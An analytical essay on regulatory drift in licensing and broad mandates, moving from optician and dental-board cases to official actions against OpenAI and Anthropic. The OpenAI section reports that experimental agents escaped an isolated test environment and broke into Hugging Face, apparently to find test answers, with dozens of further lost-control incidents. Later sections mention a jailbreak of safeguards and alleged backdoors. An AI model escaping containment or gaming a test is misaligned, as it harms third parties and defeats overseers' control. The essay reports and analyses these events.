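The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling without dissent in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Justice Douglas conceded that the law "may exact a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases", but held that it was enough if legislators might have had a rational health reason. They might have thought, for instance, that every new pair of frames was a useful occasion to check for disease, although the law did not require a new examination if the optician had the old prescription on file. He also accepted the ban on examining eyes in stores as a way to free the profession from "all taints of commercialism". The American Optometric Association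 supported the law and a guild of prescription opticians opposed it, according to the court's listing in FindLaw's *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co*.

The Oklahoma legislature spelled out the restrictions itself, so that law is not an example of drift. It fits Stigler's theory that industries obtain their own regulation. Ohio and Oregon are closer to drift. Their licensing laws were meant to keep out unqualified people, but judges extended them to companies that employed qualified people.

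In 1972 the economist Lee Benham compared states and found that customers paid an average of $6.70, or 25 percent, more for glasses where optometrists could not advertise (Muris 2016). The advertising bans may not explain the whole difference, because states differ in other ways that affect prices. Benham's comparison also did not settle whether the cheaper glasses were worse.

Bond, Kwoka and colleagues later studied quality directly in *Effects of Restrictions on Advertising and Commercial Practice in the Professions* (1980), by having people buy eye examinations and glasses from optometrists in different cities. The FTC, which published the study, reported average prices of $94.46 in cities with neither optical chains nor advertising and $70.72 in cities with both. The study attributed a little more than half of the gap to the absence of chains. On average, examinations in the cheaper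 cities were just as thorough, prescriptions just as accurate and unnecessary glasses just as rare.

In *The Effect of Commercial Practice Restrictions*, Haas-Wilson found problems in how the study and an earlier one had classified metropolitan areas. But accidentally putting some cities in the wrong group would tend to hide a price difference rather than create one. Advertising rules have since loosened, and a later version of Oklahoma's law allows opticians to advertise prices under certain conditions.

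### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people without dental licenses were also doing it for less money in places such as mall kiosks. The state's Dental Practice Act prohibited unlicensed dentistry but did not mention teeth whitening, which had not existed when legislators passed the act.

The act left enforcement to a board of eight. The state's dentists elected six of the members, who had to be practicing dentists themselves. Hygienists elected the seventh, and the governor appointed one consumer. No public official could remove an elected member. Eight of the ten people who served during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

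Dentists complained to the board about their new competitors, the teeth whiteners. Most were chiefly concerned about low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle" with the whiteners.

Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 official letters ordering teeth whiteners and their suppliers to stop practicing dentistry and warning many of them that practicing without a license was a crime. It persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists and wrote to mall operators suggesting that they evict whitening kiosks. Whiteners without dental licenses left the market.

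The board could have adopted a formal rule, but a commission appointed by the legislature would have had to approve it. It could also have sued a teeth-whitening business, but then a judge would have decided whether whitening was dentistry. A threatening letter avoided both reviews, because most kiosk operators will close rather than risk prosecution to test a board's reading of the law.

In 2010, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with unfair competition. After a hearing, it rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was a safe cosmetic procedure. It ordered the board to stop sending the letters and to tell the recipients they could ask a state court for a ruling.

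The board replied that it was a state agency and that federal antitrust law does not apply to states. The justices rejected this defense by six votes to three in 2015. Justice Kennedy held that a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is exempt only if it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision as well as the procedure, must be able to veto or change it, and cannot belong to the trade. An unused power to supervise is not enough. North Carolina had not supervised the letters, and Kennedy thought its officials might not have known about them.

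Kennedy wrote that professional standards and private motives can blend in ways that are hard "even for market participants to discern". He attributed the risk to the structure of the board and did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. His argument therefore doesn't depend on proving intent, and most allegations of capture have failed because intent is hard to prove.

The case for capture is strong, though, even by Carpenter and Moss's strict standard. The complaints show what the dentists wanted, the board did it, and prices were the main concern throughout. For the board as a whole the capture was weak, because its ordinary work of licensing dentists probably still left patients better off than no licensing would have. But the capture did only harm to people who wanted cheaper teeth whitening.

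In his dissent, Alito did not deny that the board might have served dentists rather than the public. But he argued that licensing had often worked that way, that states had knowingly put practitioners in charge, and that Congress had never meant antitrust law to police how states organize their agencies. If he is right about what the states intended, the letters did not depart from the board's original purpose. However, North Carolina's act stated its purpose as protecting "public health, safety and welfare", and the board drifted from that purpose by excluding competitors without good evidence that they threatened any of these.

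### Active supervision after 2015

States mostly responded by giving other state officials power to review the boards' decisions. In 2015, Oklahoma's governor ordered boards to send certain licensing decisions to the attorney general for review. Georgia gave its governor power over board rules in 2016, and in 2017 Mississippi set up a commission of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general to review its boards' rules. Few states took the more direct step of ending practitioners' majorities on the boards.

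The ruling also helped competitors sue. In 2015 Teladoc, which provides medical consultations by phone and video, challenged a Texas Medical Board rule that generally required a doctor to see a patient in person before prescribing drugs. A federal judge blocked the rule and then refused to dismiss the case, rejecting the board's argument that the state supervised it. Texas changed its law in 2017 to allow more remote care, and Teladoc dropped the suit.

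This kind of supervision is limited because, as the U.S. Supreme Court wrote, the question is whether a restriction is really the state's own, not whether it is efficient or wise. An attorney general who reads and approves a board's order can therefore protect dentists just as well as the board could, though voters then know whom to blame. Alito also foresaw disputes about what the test meant, asking whether a "controlling number" of members had to be a majority and whether the result would have changed if most of the dentists had not offered whitening.

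### Wages, prices and quality

Economists have also tried to measure the effects of licensing beyond teeth whitening and eyeglasses. The first was Stigler, who tested his theory in two ways in his 1971 article. One test compared states' weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where roads were better.

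Stigler's second test compared licensed occupations with comparable unlicensed ones. The licensed occupations had higher incomes, and fewer of their members worked for businesses, which would have had reason to oppose licensing. But an occupation's size and its concentration in cities did not have the effects he had expected, and he claimed only modest support for his theory. The higher incomes would also be consistent with licensing meant to protect the public, because states may license the work in which mistakes do the most harm, and such work tends to pay well.

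In a national survey published in 2013, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that workers who needed a license earned about 18 percent more than those who did not, after adjusting for differences such as education and experience. Government certification, which lets workers advertise a qualification without stopping others from doing the job, made much less difference. This suggests that the power to exclude others explains part of the higher pay, but licensed workers may also be more able in ways the survey did not measure.

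Higher pay could be justified if customers got better work. In 2023 Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and consumers by about 12 percent. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset about 80 percent of the increase in prices. Most of the loss fell on workers, who had to spend time and money on training. So licensing seems to give customers something they value, but not enough to make up for the losses it causes.

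Several studies of particular services found no gain in quality from stricter licensing. In 2000 Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with stricter licensing did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied a website where people hire contractors for home repairs. Customers paid attention to prices and reviews but little to licenses. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater satisfaction. However, satisfaction is a weak measure of safety, since a homeowner may be satisfied with wiring that later starts a fire.

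The best evidence in favor of licensing comes from childbirth. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives of the time had no formal training, a mistake could kill, and families had little way to judge a midwife's skill in advance. Field had used the same difficulty in judging skill to justify licensing doctors. The studies of dentists and contractors mostly compare stricter licensing with milder, so they are weak evidence against having any standard at all. They do suggest that the first requirements achieve more than later additions.

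### Who can judge the work

In a 2017 article, law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth identified 1,790 licensing boards across the country and found that the law required about 85 percent of them, like North Carolina's dental board, to have a majority of active practitioners.

*The Licensing Racket* (2025) draws on several years of attending board meetings, mainly in Tennessee, and interviewing people involved. Boards were often strict with outsiders, such as hair braiders working without a license, but forgiving toward their own license holders, including doctors who had prescribed opioids recklessly or sexually abused patients. The book attributes much of this difference to sympathy. Board members could imagine being the colleague about to lose a career, while the patients he might harm next were not at the meetings.

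One state's meetings cannot show how common this is, and the worst cases are the most likely to end up in a book. But her account fits the disciplinary records of medical boards, which rarely act on poor care. It also shows a harm that studies of prices miss. A board that admits few people and removes almost none protects its members from discipline as well as competition, and the protection from discipline is more dangerous for patients.

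Defenders of these boards usually reply that outsiders do not know enough to judge a profession's work. Alito observed that filling the dental board with accountants would reduce self-dealing but leave regulation to people who know little about dentistry. He was right about much of a board's work. An accountant cannot tell whether a root canal was done competently, and a board without dentists could punish good practice or miss bad practice.

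The argument is weaker when a board decides who may compete with its members. Dentists know what whitening does to teeth, but whether customers should be free to buy it at a mall also depends on how much risk is acceptable and at what price. Dentists have their own interest in that question. They could give evidence without casting the deciding votes, as experts do in court. The FTC took roughly this approach when it heard evidence on the safety of whitening and judged it.

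Even with practitioners removed from licensing boards, officials who depend on a profession's advice may still adopt its interests. Removing them would not have preserved the cheap eye tests either, because judges in Ohio and Oregon and elected legislators in Oklahoma imposed the restrictions on optical companies.

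## Open-ended powers used on OpenAI and Anthropic

No American board licenses AI developers the way dental boards license dentists. When officials wanted to influence OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, they used powers that lawmakers had created for dealing with charities, dishonest businesses, military suppliers and exporters.

### OpenAI's charitable mission

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit's board created a for-profit company under its control, because donations could not pay for the computing power the research required. The board capped what investors and employees could earn, and any profit above the caps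 would go to the nonprofit.

In September 2024 news organizations reported that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over the company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

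The mission is as open-ended as "the public interest". Someone who wants to give everyone powerful AI quickly can claim to be serving humanity, and so can someone who wants to hold it back until it is safer.

Delaware also has a charter forfeiture law like the ones states once used against the sugar trust and the racetrack. *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 284. Revocation or forfeiture of charter* (FindLaw) lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke any corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can then appoint trustees to wind up the corporation. The section does not define those three words, and its only specific limit is that the state cannot sue over nonuse in a corporation's first two years.

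### The argument for forfeiture and OpenAI's reply

The consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to act. Its *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* argued that OpenAI had misused its corporate powers because the for-profit company now controlled the nonprofit. Its main evidence was what happened when the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Investors and others objected, Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Leaders of the safety team later left, and one complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

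Public Citizen had already asked California to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit and give its assets, which it valued at well over $30 billion, to other charities. It now wanted any payment for the company's independence to go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI. It also pointed to California's power to investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes and to suspend its registration.

The facts about the board support a concern about control. Public Citizen's other complaints, such as its objection that OpenAI had rushed out a human-sounding voice product despite known risks, would have been harder for a judge to use. To call that release a "misuse" of a charter, a judge would have to decide how much caution benefiting humanity requires.

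OpenAI changed its plan before either state went to court. On May 5, 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control and that the company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must balance a public purpose against the interests of shareholders and others. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered a petition to Bonta from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, which had also asked him to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities.

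OpenAI argued that no conversion was taking place, so Bonta had no reason to value the nonprofit's assets or give them away. Those assets were mainly its financial stakes in the company, which, according to an independent valuation, it had received at fair value in 2019. OpenAI also argued that a charity's work could properly enrich employees and investors, and compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. It added that some of its loudest critics, especially Elon Musk, ran competing businesses and would profit if it failed.

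This was a better answer about assets than about control, because a fair price in 2019 does not show that the directors of 2025 would put the mission first. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter whose signers included a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, focused on control and explained that the company's directors would by default only have to balance the mission against profit. The attorneys general could supervise the nonprofit's board but not the company's, so if the nonprofit had too little power over the company, the attorneys general would too. In theory, large shareholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, but the letter found no reported case in which any had.

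### Delaware's conditions

Jennings announced on October 28, 2025 that she would not object to the new structure. In return, OpenAI had accepted conditions that settled several questions its mission had left open.

| Question | OpenAI's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Who controls the company? | The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. |
| What is the company for? | It has the same mission as the nonprofit and follows OpenAI's published principles. |
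| What may directors consider? | On safety and security they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions or halt a release, even when the model is within the applicable risk limits. |
| Who keeps watch on the company? | The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives its directors' information. |
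| How separate are the two boards? | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, must have no seat on the company's board. |
| What does the nonprofit get? | It has access to the company's research, models, technology and staff. |
| How does the state learn of changes? | The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in governance. |

An official can check most of these duties without a theory of what benefits humanity, for example by counting the directors who sit on both boards. The rule on what directors may consider met much of the critics' main objection, but only for safety and security. In decisions about prices or partnerships, the directors can still weigh shareholders' profits. None of the conditions restored the caps on investors' returns, which OpenAI was abandoning. The critics thought that removing the caps could transfer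 extraordinary wealth from the public to investors.

The conditions also define who decides more precisely than what is safe. The committee can halt a model, but the conditions do not say that it must halt one with particular faults. It would therefore be hard to prove that the committee had broken its promise by letting a risky project continue.

Jennings's review of OpenAI looks like a broad mandate working as intended. She was using her power for its normal purpose, protecting a charity's mission, and OpenAI's original plan was a concrete threat to the nonprofit's control. It is harder to compare the review with similar cases because few charities own anything like OpenAI. The petitioners cited the nonprofit health providers that became businesses in the 1990s, but OpenAI answered that the actions against those providers had relied on specific laws that did not cover OpenAI. The nonprofit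 kept its control, and OpenAI got a structure that could attract investors. Bargaining privately with a rich company risks capture, but Jennings hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and there is no good evidence that OpenAI dictated the terms.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, took part in an intrusion lasting about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

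Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in exchange for a binding agreement with security commitments, according to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter relaying a Politico report. He opened an investigation in September 2026 and sued on November 16. At least in the claims that news reports describe, he relied on two broad laws rather than that agreement. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers the public and that its promises about safety were deceptive.

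According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

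An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that California's suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. As of early December 2026, no judge had ruled on the state's allegations.

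The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The fixed penalty gives OpenAI little idea of what it might have to pay, because the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The two defendants would owe $400,000 in all if each of 80 incidents were one violation, and $5 billion if each of a million misled users were.

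The deception claim fits the law's purpose well, because a judge can compare what OpenAI knew with what it told the public. The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove deception by itself, since a company can publish some incidents without implying there were no others. The nuisance claim gives the court much more freedom, because it could lead a judge to decide how a laboratory should run its experiments. The harm so far also seems modest, but preventing a more destructive attack is a reasonable use of a law against public dangers, even if nobody who wrote it imagined AI agents.

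OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit, because other developers' models have also entered outside systems during tests. Bonta has said he is watching the rest of the industry. Political bias seems unlikely, since Republican officials have pursued the same incident. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena in August, and fifteen Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence (Park, 2026, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*). Rivals may gain if OpenAI has to slow down, but none of the reports suggests that they instigated the suit.

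### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, now calling itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

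In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military may use lawful tools.

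According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that it had three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the government can't do without it.

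Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some up to six months. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", announced the designation, and prohibited military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. He made the formal determination on March 3.

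The determination relied on two laws. The first dates from 2010, when Congress feared attacks through the global trade in computer parts. It covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Early Pentagon instructions attributed this danger to foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. The second, a similar law from 2018, ends its list of threats with "otherwise manipulate".

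The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the military call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits.

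That proposal is the government's most concrete evidence of an operational problem. A commander would not want to call a supplier during a battle. But the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by buying from someone else, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### How the courts read "supply chain risk"

On March 9, Anthropic sued in California over the 2010 law and in Washington over the 2018 law, which must be challenged directly in the federal appeals court there. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim in the California case, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misapplied the law.

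Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. A deployed Claude model does not change, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new one before using it. The government had abandoned its claim about backdoors and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's AI. Its remaining argument was a lack of "trust", based largely on Anthropic's public criticism.

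The 2010 law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He asserted this, but the record contained no evidence that officials had considered any. The law did not let him ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Anthropic about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

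The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court called Anthropic's possible losses a "relatively contained risk" and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war. On September 25 it voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law.

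CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges disagreed mainly about whether the law requires bad intent. The majority concluded that to "manipulate" a system can mean to control it skillfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something, so the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the same terms as covering deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

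The security argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. A supplier that objects to some lawful uses might train its next model to refuse them, and tests cannot fully reveal how an AI model will behave. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty of letting an essential supplier keep control over lawful military uses.

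This is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. It is a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur, since every supplier's model is a black box and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance while the same two restrictions were in place.

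The designation does poorly on most of the tests for drift. Congress passed the older law to stop hidden attacks, but officials did not show that Anthropic was planning one, and they conceded that its models were no more dangerous than its rivals'. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. That alone does not show capture, because OpenAI could benefit without asking for the designation. The president's and Hegseth's posts are much stronger evidence of political use, although the appeals court found no violation of the Constitution. One designation would not amount to lasting drift, but the September ruling makes it easier for later officials to use the 2018 law in the same way. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November.

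### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

In April, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it for defensive work. This skill gave the government other reasons to worry about Anthropic's models and to want them. Several federal agencies began discussing or using Mythos, which Lin thought was inconsistent with the claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

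Mythos also prompted an executive order on June 2 that set up voluntary government evaluations of frontier AI. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, on a Friday afternoon, the government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national's access to Mythos 5 and the related Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not comply without disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

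The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about selling computer chips to China, but it had never before used one so broadly.

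According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping hackers. The letter gave no details, and officials had described the problem only verbally. Anthropic said the method had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its release. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards could not be perfect but argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

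Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations to use Mythos 5 again. A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that the department had worked to keep America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security". The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government.

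The export controls are harder to judge than the supply chain designation. Keeping dangerous technology from foreign enemies is a proper purpose for export law, and a model that can find software flaws might be such a technology. But a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals could use the jailbreak too. The ban worked against those criminals only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

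The government issued no comparable order to OpenAI, even though Anthropic said GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Because this happened during the Pentagon dispute, it raised suspicion of a grudge. But two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, which suggests they were worried about more than one company. Anthropic's competitors may have gained customers during the shutdown. Another private company had reported the jailbreak, but that does not show it wanted the models withdrawn. There is less evidence of political use here than in the designation, partly because the government explained so little.

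### Whether this is unwritten licensing

OpenAI agreed to the request and on June 26 released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called the delay "bad news" for users. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release. In early August, the government reportedly completed its voluntary framework for new models but did not make it public.

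The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to a licensing system, even though no statute requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. A developer that has seen the government shut down a competitor's product will probably ask first and agree to wait if requested. The center worries that officials could secretly let one political party use a new model before an election, or delay a model whose maker competes with a company in which the president has invested.

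Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He opposes making AI companies seek approval as drug makers do from the Food and Drug Administration, but he thinks the present arrangement may be worse because a formal agency has to give technical reasons that a company can dispute. The government had withheld models and then released them, and nobody outside knew why it had considered them too dangerous at first and safe enough later.

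A liberal and a libertarian group agree on the criticism, which makes it less likely to be merely partisan. But one order and one known request in a single month are little evidence of a system. The claim that fear made OpenAI cooperate is plausible but unproven, since the company may have shared the government's concern or wanted good relations with a large customer.

The security case for acting informally is that a model can give hundreds of millions of users a dangerous ability before Congress or a court can respond, and that publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers. Just Security notes that, without broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off orders to use. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself thinks the government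 should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set by statute.

These arguments justify speed and some secrecy toward the public, but they do not explain why officials could not give Anthropic a written description of the flaw they wanted it to fix, or publish general criteria so that other developers would know what to expect.

Developers also have a practical reason not to challenge informal pressure in court. Anthropic got Fable back in nineteen days by negotiating, while its lawsuit over the supply chain designation was still unresolved after eight months. A company whose models may be outdated within a year will usually prefer to negotiate, so judges may rarely get to decide whether such orders are lawful.

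## What the cases share and which safeguards worked

Anthropic preferred a deal to a long lawsuit, as others had before it. North Carolina's teeth whiteners and Paramount also gave in before any court had ruled. So many disputes end this way that it is hard to say how well any safeguard works.

| Power | Governing words | Who decides | Sanction | Main form of drift | What stopped or limited it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
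| Business charters, 1890–1927 | "Abuse" or misuse of corporate powers | The attorney general sues and a judge rules | Dissolution, loss of one power, or a fine | Moralism, in the Sunday baseball case | Broader charters, competition between states and, for baseball, a new statute |
| Charters of associations | Purposes "intended and contemplated" by a charter; "sufficient cause" | Legislators grant charters, the attorney general sues and a judge rules | Refusal, dissolution, or expulsion from the state | Political use | Easier incorporation and the NAACP rulings; in Texas, the attorney general dropped several suits after an election |
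| Radio licenses, 1927–1943 | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" | A federal commission | Loss of the license or a worse frequency | Moralism, with some advantage to commercial stations | Very little, since courts mostly upheld the commission |
| Broadcasting since 1949 | The same words, and "indecent" | The FCC | Fines, nonrenewal and delay | Political use, and moralism over indecency | Repeal of the fairness doctrine, a 2012 ruling on fair notice, and a temporary order protecting ABC |
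| Admission to professions | "Good moral character" | Examiners, then judges | Refusal or loss of a license | Moralism, with political use after the Second World War | Rulings that required a link to the work, and recent statutes |
| Boards run by their trades | "Reputable" colleges; the practice of dentistry | Mostly members of the trade | Exclusion from the trade | Capture | The FTC and the US Supreme Court, in the teeth-whitening case |
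| AI companies | "Manipulate" or "subvert"; "unfair" practices; a charity's mission | Federal officials and state attorneys general | Lost customers, a halt to a model, or fines | Political use, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | One court ruled against the Pentagon and another for it |

Political use appears mainly where one official, or a commission close to the president, chooses whom to pursue. Capture is clearest where members of a trade decide who may compete with them. Moralism is harder to tie to one kind of institution, since judges, commissioners and bar examiners all practiced it, probably because officials need no political motive or competitor to act on disapproval they share with their community.

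The table leaves out the cases in which broad mandates served their purpose. Ohio stopped a company from passing off margarine as butter, the radio commission reduced interference, viewers in Mississippi got rid of a segregationist broadcaster, and Delaware kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control. In each case, officials relied on wording as vague as that in the bad cases.

### Whether vague words are enough

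A Tennessee trial court revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter for repeatedly playing on Sundays. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a chapter of an online legal casebook, recounts that the Tennessee Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1912 because the offense was too minor to justify forfeiture. Fifteen years later, in a similar charter case, Pennsylvania's judges ruled against the Philadelphia Athletics over a single Sunday game. The penalty was milder, because the club lost only the right to play on Sundays, but the two courts still disagreed about how serious an offense had to be before a state could use its charter power.

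Barber licensing shows even more clearly that decisions under a vague standard can be lenient. For *Barbers, Caregivers, and the “Disciplinary Subject”*, Ewald (2019) interviewed staff who handled barber licenses in 25 jurisdictions. Staff in most of them said the state approved the great majority of applicants with criminal records. Seven of these states required some version of good moral character. An official in Ohio, one of the seven, said, "We license felons every day." Kentucky had the requirement too, but its board did not ask about convictions.

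Most members of a barber board are usually barbers, who gain from having fewer competitors, and refusing a license shuts an applicant out of the trade. So even a vague standard, a severe sanction and a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome do not always produce harsh decisions. One possible reason is that too few applicants have criminal records for excluding them to reduce competition much. In Texas they made up about 6 percent of applicants.

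Officials can also misuse fairly precise laws. Alabama expelled the NAACP for failing to register before doing business in the state. The attorney general's freedom to choose whom to pursue mattered more than the law's wording. Precise wording makes it easier to compare offenders, but officials can still pursue one and ignore another.

A severe sanction gives officials leverage, particularly over people who cannot wait for a ruling. But the campaign against indecency relied mostly on fines, and the dental board needed only warning letters.

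On this evidence, vague wording in a mandate makes drift easier but does not cause it by itself. Usually, an official was also free to choose targets, or a board profited from the result. The moral cases fit this pattern less well. In the case involving Bono, for example, nobody had much to gain from restricting his speech.

### How often officials refuse or revoke

These cases cannot settle the question, because most of them became known through a lawsuit or a scandal, and routine decisions leave much less of a record.

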